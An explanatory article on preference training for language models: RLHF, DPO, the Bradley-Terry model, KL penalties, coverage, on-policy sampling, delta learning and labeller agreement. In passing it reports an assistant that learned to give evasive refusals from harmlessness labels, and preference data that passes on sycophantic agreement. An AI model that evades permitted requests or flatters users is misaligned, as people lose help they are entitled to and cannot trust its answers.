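# Training sequence models on preferences: how RLHF and direct preference optimisation work and what they assume

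## What preference training is and the concepts it uses

Preference training, or preference optimisation, adjusts an already trained model to produce outputs that people prefer. Developers take two or more outputs for the same request, ask a person or an automated judge which is better, and use these judgements to make outputs like the preferred ones more probable. OpenAI announced in 2022 that it had trained ChatGPT this way, and the method has since become a standard stage in building language models. Researchers have also applied it to models that generate images, proteins, molecules and robot actions.

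Preference training has two main methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a second model, the reward model, to give outputs scores that agree with the judges' choices, and then trains the original model to earn high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the original model directly on the judges' choices, without a reward model. In their standard forms, both methods have the same mathematical objective and make the same assumption about how judges choose.

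### How a sequence model gives a string a probability

A sequence model assigns probabilities to, or generates, ordered strings of tokens. For a language model a token is a word or a piece of one; for a protein model it is usually an amino acid. Most language models write from left to right. At each position the model takes in everything so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. By the chain rule of probability, the product of these numbers is the probability of the whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

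$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of France?" and the response has three tokens, "It", "is" and "Paris". Say the model gives "It" a probability of 0.2 as the first token, "is" a probability of 0.9 after "It", and "Paris" a probability of 0.8 after "It is". The response then has probability 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.144. (A real response also has an end marker, which is one more token with its own probability.)

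The product is inconveniently small for a response of several hundred tokens, so people usually work with its logarithm, the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Here the sum is −1.609 − 0.105 − 0.223 = −1.937. Each term is zero or negative, so a longer response generally has a lower log-likelihood, regardless of its quality.

Computing this sum takes little compute. A left-to-right model can score all the tokens of a response in one pass, even if a person or another model wrote it. Preference training relies on this constantly. A diffusion model, which refines a whole output from noise over many steps, has no such sum.

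### What imitation leaves undone

Developers first train a language model on a large amount of text, mostly from the web, by raising the log-likelihood of that text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues documents. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how a base model and a further-trained model respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base answered George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by further training a model from the same family, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

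Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) achieves much of this. Developers collect prompts with good responses and continue the same next-token training on them. They usually leave the prompt tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to answer questions rather than predict them. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT. Tülu 3 used around a million examples, most of them synthetic.

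But SFT still trains the model to imitate human text, and raising the likelihood of that text is not the same as raising quality. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave three reasons. The loss does not distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym. It rewards the model for putting probability on every demonstration, including the poor ones. And a model trained only to continue human text must continue its own text in use, where its mistakes can lead to text unlike anything in its training data.

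The Paris example illustrates the first problem. If the demonstration is "It is Paris", the model's uncertainty about how to begin contributes 1.609 to the loss, and its uncertainty about which city to name contributes 0.223. The wording therefore receives about seven times as much of the training signal as the fact.

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a plain-language account of the same project, adds that a model trained to predict what a human would say may make up facts when it is unsure. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) similarly argues that if half of all people hold some misconception, a model should know about it, but nobody wants the model to assert it half of the time. SFT also never shows the model a bad response marked as bad.

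The early evidence does not settle whether developers could simply buy better demonstrations instead of training on preferences. OpenAI acknowledged that, because of the cost, it had not compared its method with spending a similar budget on high-quality demonstrations. Lambert, an experienced practitioner, reports that many companies in 2023 believed instruction tuning was enough and that those that embraced RLHF early came out ahead, but this is an interpretation of what happened in the industry rather than a controlled comparison.

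### Why developers collect comparisons

The case against relying on demonstrations alone is that people can often recognise good behaviour that they cannot produce. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. It is hard to see how a person would demonstrate a backflip with such a body, and it is also hard to write a formula that rewards one. Choosing the better of two short clips is easy, and 900 such choices, made in less than an hour, were enough to train the robot. For text, the argument is mostly about the effort of collecting data. Rafailov and colleagues note that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

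Comparisons can work better than scores out of ten, partly because people use such scales inconsistently and partly because scores can vary widely in scale, which makes them harder to predict. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in early experiments that labellers struggled to make fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number, while on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as numbers. Christiano and colleagues compared the two using a simulated judge that could supply exact scores. On the robot tasks, predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting scores, probably because the scores varied so much in scale. On Atari video games, where clipping the rewards had largely removed that problem, neither kind of label was consistently better.

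The usual unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label for the preferred one. The label is relative, so, as Lambert points out, a pair can be useful even if both responses are correct or both are wrong. Labels are also noisy. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four texts themselves, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Any method that learns from such labels needs a model of how a judge can prefer the worse response.

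### From comparisons to rewards: the Bradley-Terry model

The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which comes from a 1952 paper on the statistics of paired comparisons. It gives each response a hidden score, the reward $r$, and assumes that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

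The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A difference of zero gives 0.5, and a large positive difference gives a probability close to 1. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimated chance of winning.

In a toy example, one prompt has exactly three possible responses, A, B and C. Before preference training, the model produces them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the model's most likely response is the worst one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges prefer C to A with probability σ(2) = 0.881. They prefer B to A, and C to B, with probability σ(1) = 0.731, because the rewards in each pair differ by 1.

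In practice, only the choices are observed, so the rewards have to be inferred from them. If C wins 881 of 1,000 comparisons with A, the odds are 881 to 119, and the natural logarithm of those odds is 2.0, which is the gap in reward. Noise in the choices helps, because judges who always chose C would show that it is better but not by how much. No amount of data can recover the absolute level of the rewards, because rewards of 10, 11 and 12 predict exactly the same choices as 0, 1 and 2.

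The model is convenient, but real preferences violate its assumptions, for instance when people prefer A to B and B to C, yet prefer C to A (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*).

### The shared objective: reward, KL divergence and beta

The terms for the next step come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to earn reward. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A language model is a policy in this sense. The prompt x is the situation, the complete response y is the action, and the policy is the distribution π(y | x). In preference training, "the policy" means the model being trained.

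The people training the model want to limit how much it changes, so they keep a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the one produced by SFT. This copy is the reference model, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In the toy case, it is the model with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

The usual measure of how far the policy has moved is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

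The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's responses, of the log of the ratio between each response's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. If the policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the starting model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.3) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2) = 0.275. A real language model has too many possible responses to sum over, so developers sample some from the policy and average the log ratio, using each response's log-likelihood under both models.

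Both RLHF and DPO look for the policy that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The objective is the expected reward of the policy's responses over a collection of prompts $\mathcal{D}$, minus beta (β) times the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, averaged over the same prompts. The developer picks beta, a positive number. The larger it is, the more the objective penalises departure from the reference model, as three candidate policies for the toy case show.

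| Policy (A, B, C) | Expected reward | KL divergence | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Shifted towards C (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 1.30 | 0.275 | 1.03 | 1.27 |
| Always C (0, 0, 1) | 2.00 | 1.609 | 0.39 | 1.84 |

With beta at 1, the moderate shift is best, and always answering C is worse than not training at all. With beta at 0.1, always answering C is best. The value of beta only matters relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling beta and every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the ranking unchanged, so it does no harm that comparisons can't be used to determine the absolute level of the rewards.

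The penalty is useful because in practice $r$ is an estimate from a limited set of comparisons, and it is trustworthy only for responses similar to those in the set. In the toy case the rewards are true, so C really is the best response. Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues both use the penalty to keep the policy to responses for which the reward model is reliable. They also use it to preserve variety, because a policy that maximises reward alone ends up giving its single top-scoring response every time. In their experiments on writing style, Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to judge only the style, and relied on the penalty to keep the policy close enough to the reference model that the text stayed coherent and on topic.

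### Two routes to the same objective

RLHF handles the objective in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model to the preference pairs, choosing its parameters so that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts the judges' labels as well as possible. Then the policy generates new responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the score minus the KL penalty. This second stage repeats many thousands of times. It requires keeping several large models in memory and generating a lot of text, but it trains the policy on responses that nobody has labelled.

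Rafailov and colleagues based DPO on the relation between a reward function and the best policy for the objective above. The reward function determines that policy, and the relation can be inverted to write the reward in terms of the policy and the reference model. The log ratio of the two models' probabilities, times beta, then replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula. DPO therefore trains the policy to classify stored pairs correctly, with no separate reward model and no text generation during training. RLHF and DPO share an objective, but they do not necessarily produce the same model from a limited dataset.

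### A short history

Earlier researchers had trained agents on human ratings, but in simple settings. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind applied the approach to deep neural networks. People compared clips one or two seconds long. On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward; results on Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a pretrained language model, GPT-2, in 2019. For writing in a given style, 5,000 comparisons were enough, but training on 60,000 comparisons of summaries produced models they called "smart copiers", which mostly copied whole sentences from the source. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues supervised their labellers much more closely. Human judges preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written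 ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times the size with only supervised training. Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from single tasks to general instructions with InstructGPT in 2022, and OpenAI used nearly the same method for ChatGPT later that year.

Rafailov and colleagues published DPO in May 2023, but it had little effect for some months. Lambert, who worked on Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, two of the models that changed this, attributes the breakthrough to a lower learning rate. DPO and its many variants then dominated openly published recipes through 2024. Since then the fastest-moving work has been in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer is right and nobody needs to state a preference. Developers now often use both kinds of training. For example, the last stage of training for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model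 from 2025, combined checkable problems with reward models for general preferences. In many 2026 recipes, developers also train separate specialist models and then distil them into one.

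## Generating the responses to be compared

Responses are on-policy if they are sampled from the current policy and off-policy if they come from anywhere else, such as an older version of the policy, a different model or a person. Training is offline if it uses a fixed dataset and online if it generates new responses along the way. A dataset sampled from the reference model is on-policy at the first step of training and becomes less so as the policy moves away from that model.

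### Prompts, samples and pairs

Developers first choose the prompts, which should resemble the requests people will make of the finished model and exclude the questions later used to test it. The Allen Institute for AI assembled 200,000 prompts for its open reasoning model Olmo 3 Think, and its report *Olmo 3* (2025) lists them by source. About 41,000 came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Roughly 19,000 were for mathematics, 23,000 for programming and 12,000 for safety. The team also checked all the prompts for overlap with its test sets.

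The developer then chooses a model to write the responses. Sampling from the current policy gives comparisons between responses it actually produces, including its mistakes, but the developer has to sample again whenever the policy changes. Sampling once from the starting model takes less compute, and works as long as the policy stays close to that model. A stronger model can supply responses that the policy could not yet write, though the policy may be very unlikely to produce anything like them. Many open recipes combine these sources. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes how Tülu 3's developers used a pool of strong models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, to generate responses to 271,000 prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the responses. For each prompt, the developers took the highest-scoring response as the preferred one and paired it with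 a lower-scoring one.

The number of samples per prompt matters most when good responses are rare. In the toy case with responses A, B and C, the starting model produces the best response, C, with probability 0.2. Two samples include C 36% of the time, and eight samples include it 83% of the time. If C had probability 0.001, eight samples would include it less than 1% of the time, and the developer would need about 693 samples for an even chance of including it. Judges can only choose among the responses they are shown, so sampling from a model works only if that model sometimes produces a good response.

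Temperature controls how varied the samples are. The sampler raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. If A, B and C were single tokens, a temperature of 0.5 would cut C's probability from 0.2 to 0.105, and a temperature of 2 would raise it to 0.263. A very low temperature tends to produce two nearly identical responses, and a very high one produces nonsense. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) drew two responses per prompt from the policy at a temperature of 0.9. In one experiment, Geng and colleagues instead used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. They could do this because the two responses came from different models.

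The developer then has to pick two of the sampled responses to compare. The simplest method is to pick two at random. Picking the best and the worst gives more reliable labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges order C and A correctly 88% of the time, but neighbours such as B and A only 73% of the time. A compromise is to pair the best of K samples with one random sample. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) analysed this in a simplified model where each response is a single number. Best-of-K pairs carried more information about the right parameters than two random samples when the policy's typical answer was far from the target, but less when it was close. The developer can also skip the scoring and always prefer the response from the stronger of two models, which relies on that model being better often enough.

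### Coverage

Coverage is how fully a dataset includes the responses that the trained model might give. If judges in the toy case compare only A and B, the DPO loss depends on the policy only through the ratio of B's probability to A's. With beta at 1 and enough comparisons to reveal the true reward gap of 1, the loss is lowest when this ratio is *e* times its starting value, or 0.6 × 2.718 = 1.63. The loss does not determine how much probability C gets.

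| Policy | A | B | C | B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.60 |
| Lowest DPO loss, C rare | 0.376 | 0.614 | 0.010 | 1.63 |
| Lowest DPO loss, C common | 0.038 | 0.062 | 0.900 | 1.63 |
| Best policy for the shared objective | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.63 |

C is the best response here, but the loss would be the same if C were gibberish. Kim, Bai and colleagues prove that if a policy minimises the DPO loss, it will still do so after the probabilities of all the responses in the data are scaled down by a common factor and the freed probability is spread over the other responses in any way.

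RLHF trained on the same comparisons also has no evidence about C, so the reward model's score for C is only a guess. However, the KL penalty limits the effect of that guess. If the score is anywhere between 0 and 2, the policy that maximises the objective gives C a probability between 0.13 and 0.53. The penalty covers C as well as A and B because the policy generates its own responses during RLHF, and the penalty applies to whatever it generates.

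Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turned this difference into theorems. They measure coverage by the largest factor by which a policy can raise the probability of any response above its probability under the reference model:

$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

Global coverage means the bound holds for every policy, including one that always gives the reference model's least likely response. Local coverage means it holds for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. In the toy case, the global constant is 5, because a policy that always answers C raises C's probability from 0.2 to 1. For policies within a KL divergence of 0.275, the constant is about 2.7.

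Write $J$ for the shared objective, $\pi^*$ for the policy that maximises it, and ε for the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's own responses. For DPO, the learned reward is the implicit one, computed from the policy. Song and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) = O\big(C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big), \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}) = O\big(C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

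Global coverage is enough for DPO, and local coverage is enough for RLHF. A counterexample with three responses shows that DPO also needs global coverage. The reference model gives the third response a probability of zero. If DPO learns the rewards of the other two almost perfectly, but each slightly too low, their probabilities add up to slightly less than one, and the third response gets the remainder. With an error of 0.01 in each reward and a beta of 0.1, that remainder is 9.5%. The reference model never produces the third response, so the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is infinite, and its score on the objective is minus infinity.

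The result for RLHF also assumes that the reward model's scores have fixed upper and lower limits. Song and colleagues acknowledge that an unlimited score for the third response would break RLHF in the same way. They defend the assumption by pointing out that practitioners routinely clip or normalise rewards, while nothing similar limits DPO's implicit reward. The counterexample is also more extreme than what happens in practice, because a language model normally gives every string a probability above zero. The global constant is then finite but enormous, which makes the guarantee for DPO too weak to be useful. The local constant can also be very large.

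The theorems also describe the worst case, in which learning about one response reveals nothing about others. Real networks share parameters across responses, so what happens outside the data depends on how the network generalises. When Kim, Bai and colleagues trained a model for one step on a single pair, the probability of a response similar in meaning to the preferred one rose too, although that response was not in the data. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses on a line, one of them halfway between the others. Comparisons that leave out the best response can still reveal which direction along the line is better, and a policy that is linear in position will then favour the best response.

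### Adding fresh samples to DPO

In the version of RLHF that Song and colleagues analyse, the new samples have no labels and are used only to apply the reward and the KL penalty to the current policy's responses. They therefore proposed a fix for DPO, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), that needs no new labels or separate reward model. At each step, HyPO calculates the ordinary DPO loss on stored pairs, samples some responses from the current policy, and uses those samples to penalise KL divergence from the reference model.

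Song and colleagues compared HyPO with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using two models from the open Pythia family and three random seeds. They measured the win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
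| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The theory predicts the fall in KL divergence. HyPO's win rates were still below published ones for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm most often used in RLHF. The results were less clear on general chat, where the team could train only the last four layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. HyPO beat DPO by 2.3 percentage points, after correction for length, on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison with a reference model's answers. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten, DPO lowered the model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

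### Repeating the process in rounds

HyPO keeps the same pairs, whereas iterative DPO replaces them. The developer samples pairs of responses from the current policy, has them labelled, trains on them with DPO, and repeats with the new policy. People also call this online DPO, especially when the batches are small. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), early proponents of the method, argued in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that methods using a fixed dataset need it to cover all possible prompts and responses evenly, which is infeasible when the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. Versions of the method use different reference models. Xiong and colleagues keep the original starting model throughout, while others use the policy from the previous round. Using the previous policy allows more drift from the starting model, because each round's penalty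 applies only to the movement in that round.

Kim, Yun and colleagues offer an explanation for why the rounds help. Training on the first batch, sampled from the starting model, moves the policy somewhat closer to the best one. The improved policy produces the relevant responses more often, so the next batch is more informative and the next step more accurate. Training can therefore improve coverage beyond that of the starting model.

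They also derive how many preference pairs each method needs. Let C be a coverage constant that is large when the starting model rarely samples the responses that matter for the best policy, R an upper bound on the distance between the best policy's parameters and the starting ones, and ε the error the developer will tolerate. In the worst case, an offline method needs on the order of C/ε² pairs. On-policy DPO needs roughly the larger of R²/ε² and C × ln(R/ε), over a number of rounds that grows only with ln(R/ε). If C is 10,000, R is 5 and ε is 0.1, then ignoring constants and smaller factors, an offline method needs a million pairs and on-policy DPO needs about 39,000.

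The proof assumes that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, that true rewards are bounded, and that the policy is a simple one whose log-probabilities are linear in known features. It also requires each batch to contain at least roughly C pairs. A starting model that almost never produces a good response will therefore need an enormous first batch, even when training is split into rounds. For the same simple policies, Kim, Yun and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing half of each batch from the policy and half from a fixed set of responses, selected in advance to be as informative as possible about every feature. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of pairs no longer depends on C.

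Their experiments used ordinary on-policy DPO. On the Reddit summaries, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model for five rounds, with a larger reward model as the judge. The offline run made five passes over the first round's pairs, so both runs began with identical data. The on-policy model kept improving, while the offline one levelled off early and then got worse. But the on-policy run used about five times as many labels, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of fresh samples from that of more data.

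On general chat, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had a length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of 32.0% before training. Three on-policy rounds raised it to 39.8%, 43.2% and then 45.4%. Three offline passes reached 41.3%, better than one on-policy round, and the offline model also did slightly better on a test of truthfulness.

Kim, Bai and colleagues obtained smaller gains by improving only the preferred responses. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with responses from many models. For a second model, they sampled responses from the starting model and used the one with the highest reward as the preferred response. For a third, they sampled from the second model and continued training it. The second model beat the first in 52.7% of comparisons, and the third beat the second in 52.1% and the first in 58.6%. The third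 model's additional stage of training may account for some of its lead.

### What generation costs

Fresh labels are expensive if people provide them, since annotators have to keep pace with a model that is constantly changing. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, reduce the need for them by reusing old data. At each step their algorithm, HPO, adds a newly labelled pair to the new data it has collected, mixes in a sample of pairs from an existing dataset, and encourages the policy to try responses that it has not been giving. They prove that this combination can need fewer samples than either purely offline or purely online training. (Despite the similar name, it is a different method from HyPO, which collects no new labels.)

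When a reward model does the labelling, the main resource used is computation. The policy generates several responses to every prompt in the pool, the reward model scores them, and the policy is then trained on the results. One way to reduce the computation is to train only on the pairs with the largest gaps in score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, find two problems with this. The developer still has to generate and score all the responses before discarding any, so generation takes as much computation as before. And although a large gap in score shows that one response is much better than the other, the policy may have nothing left to learn from the pair.

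Their system, DOTA, instead estimates how much each pair would change the policy. The exact size of the update depends on the probabilities of both responses under the policy and the reference model. Online training can keep these two models close together, so Zhang and colleagues ignore the reference model and use only the ratio of the two responses' likelihoods under the policy, which takes a single pass. DOTA works in rounds and uses these estimates to select promising prompts before generating responses to them. In tests with three models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on two datasets and 13 test tasks, it cut the total computation to about a third without reducing performance.

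### Learning from two weak responses

Geng and colleagues found that the data often doesn't need to contain responses as good as the ones the developer wants, although the coverage results seem to imply that it should. Their delta learning hypothesis is that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even if both are worse than what it already writes.

An experiment on formatting shows how DPO can push a model far beyond its training data. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4, closer to the number in the data. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. DPO on the reversed pairs reduced it to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost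 unchanged. Such generalisation outside the data's coverage is also a risk, because it can produce responses nobody wants.

Geng and colleagues took the supervised version of Tülu 3, with 8 billion parameters, and replaced its preference data with responses from two small Qwen 2.5 models. They always labelled the 3-billion-parameter model's response as better than the 1.5-billion-parameter model's. The average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 data. Generating the responses took about 6% of the computation, and the method didn't need GPT-4o's labels, which had cost around $10,000. Labelling by model size was crude but fairly accurate, matching GPT-4o's labels on 80.5% of the pairs.

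Geng and colleagues then trained on all 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen models. Performance rose with the average quality gap between the paired responses, then levelled off once the gap reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale. The quality of the preferred response also mattered, but only up to about the level of the model being trained. Two pairings, which preferred the 72-billion-parameter model to the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one, left the policy worse than before training. Both responses became less probable during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that this hurts most when both are better than what the policy can write.

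A proof supports the hypothesis for a much simpler learner, a linear classifier trained on the labels of two weak teachers. Subtracting the weaker teacher's influence from the stronger one's leaves a net push towards the truth, plus some noise from the teachers' mistakes. In high dimensions this noise rarely reinforces the learner's own mistakes. The proof assumes that the teachers' differences are mostly unrelated to anything harmful, and recent work questions whether this holds for language models.

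Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point out that two models also differ in ways unrelated to quality. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, and the larger model's response is always labelled as preferred. Choosing the response with bullet points, and tossing a coin when both or neither have them, then picks the preferred response 75% of the time. More data doesn't help, because the same differences recur across the pairs. If the responses come from many models, any one stylistic feature appears in both preferred and rejected responses, so it is less useful for predicting which response is preferred.

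The measurements fit this account. Responses from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model were longer than those from the 0.6-billion-parameter one in 82% of pairs, compared with 55% in a dataset from many models with an AI judge. A pair of OLMo 2 models had no such difference in length, but a classifier that used only the formatting of their answers to maths problems could still tell them apart well. Training on the judged data raised a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training on data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.1 points on average. Data from nine generators without a judge gave better results than data from single pairs for three of four trained models, but the results were still well below those from the judged data.

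This conflicts with the results of Geng and colleagues, who had matched the judged data for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model as well as for Tülu 3. The two teams trained different models on responses from different generators, and Curci and colleagues did not test the Qwen 2.5 pair that had worked best. They also did not remove the stylistic differences and retrain, so the evidence that style causes the shortfall is indirect. This suggests that the method can work well with a suitable pair of models, but that a developer should not count on it. The pairs may also pass on other traits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that delta-learning pairs on neutral subjects can pass on a tendency to agree with the user.

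Olmo 3's developers used delta learning on a large scale. Training Olmo 3 Think further to imitate reasoning from Qwen 3's 32-billion-parameter model made it worse, so they used the same kind of text as the preferred responses in preference pairs and took the rejected responses from the 0.6-billion-parameter model. They filtered the preferred responses for unsuitable topics and mentions of other developers' models, but left the rejected ones unfiltered because mistakes in them might make the contrast more useful. They found that training on these pairs for too long was harmful, so they tuned the size of the dataset. Few open models wrote out their reasoning at the time, which made it hard to assemble a varied pool of models to generate responses. Such a pool was available for Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a long reasoning trace, and adding pairs from many models, labelled by an AI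 judge, gave better results than delta learning alone.

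## Labelling the responses: people, AI judges and measurements

Every preference pair needs a label, which can come from a person, an AI model acting as a judge, or an automatic measurement. All three make errors. Random errors mostly slow learning down, but if the errors consistently favour one kind of response, the policy learns to produce it.

### How people compare responses

A labeller reads a prompt, two or more responses and instructions that define quality. For a narrow task, the definition can be short. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to judge how faithfully a summary conveys the original post to someone who can read only the summary. For general requests, the criteria can conflict, and the developer must decide which comes first. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first in the training data for InstructGPT, but told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first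 in the final evaluations.

Reasonable labelling instructions can still train a model to do the wrong thing. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked crowdworkers to provoke its assistant with harmful requests and pick the more harmless of two responses. Replies such as "I can't answer that" are harmless, so the workers tended to choose evasive replies, and the assistant learned to evade. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) changed the instructions for later tests. When two responses were equally harmless, workers were to prefer the one that engaged with the request and explained any objections to it. Under these instructions, the older kind of model did worse late in its training, probably because it was becoming more evasive.

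Ranking several responses at once yields more comparison pairs for the same amount of reading. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine responses give 36. Each response appears in eight of those pairs, so the pairs overlap heavily. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together as a single training item prevented the overfitting.

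In most datasets, labellers cannot call a tie. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) suggests this is because a tie seems to carry no useful information about the two responses. Developers also discard close calls afterwards. The Llama 3 team, for example, kept only pairs in which labellers had rated one response as better or significantly better than the other.

Ziegler and colleagues mixed benchmark items in with the real ones to track how reliable each labeller was. They dropped an earlier 1-to-10 rating scheme partly because it made labellers' performance hard to gauge. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers with detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback. Labellers' standards can drift during a long project, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to catch this.

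### How often people agree

Closer supervision probably explains much of the improvement in agreement between labellers and researchers across the two early OpenAI projects. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers often disagreed with the researchers about which of four texts was best, whereas Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another. Recent agreement figures are no higher overall. *TaP* (2025), which describes a system for generating preference data, reports nearly 80% agreement between people on 300 samples. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had researchers compare responses from four families of open models, with ties allowed. They excluded one of the three annotators under quality criteria set in advance, and the other two agreed on about two thirds of the items.

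| Source | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, positive-sounding text | Researcher and labeller | 44% | 25% |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | Researcher and labeller | 38% | 25% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researcher and labeller | 77% | 50% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two researchers | 73% | 50% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two training labellers | 72.6% | 50% |
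| Ouyang and colleagues | Two labellers who produced no training data | 77.3% | 50% |
| *TaP* | Two annotators | Nearly 80% | 50% |
| Awuni and colleagues, ties allowed | Two researchers | 66.5% | About 35% |

Even careful labellers may agree only 70–79% of the time. In the toy case, the reward gap between C and A is 2, so under the Bradley-Terry model two independent judges comparing them agree with probability 0.881² + 0.119² = 0.79. For B and A, where the gap is 1, they agree only 61% of the time. The agreement rate therefore depends on the reward gap between the responses as well as on how good the labellers are, which makes rates from different datasets hard to compare.

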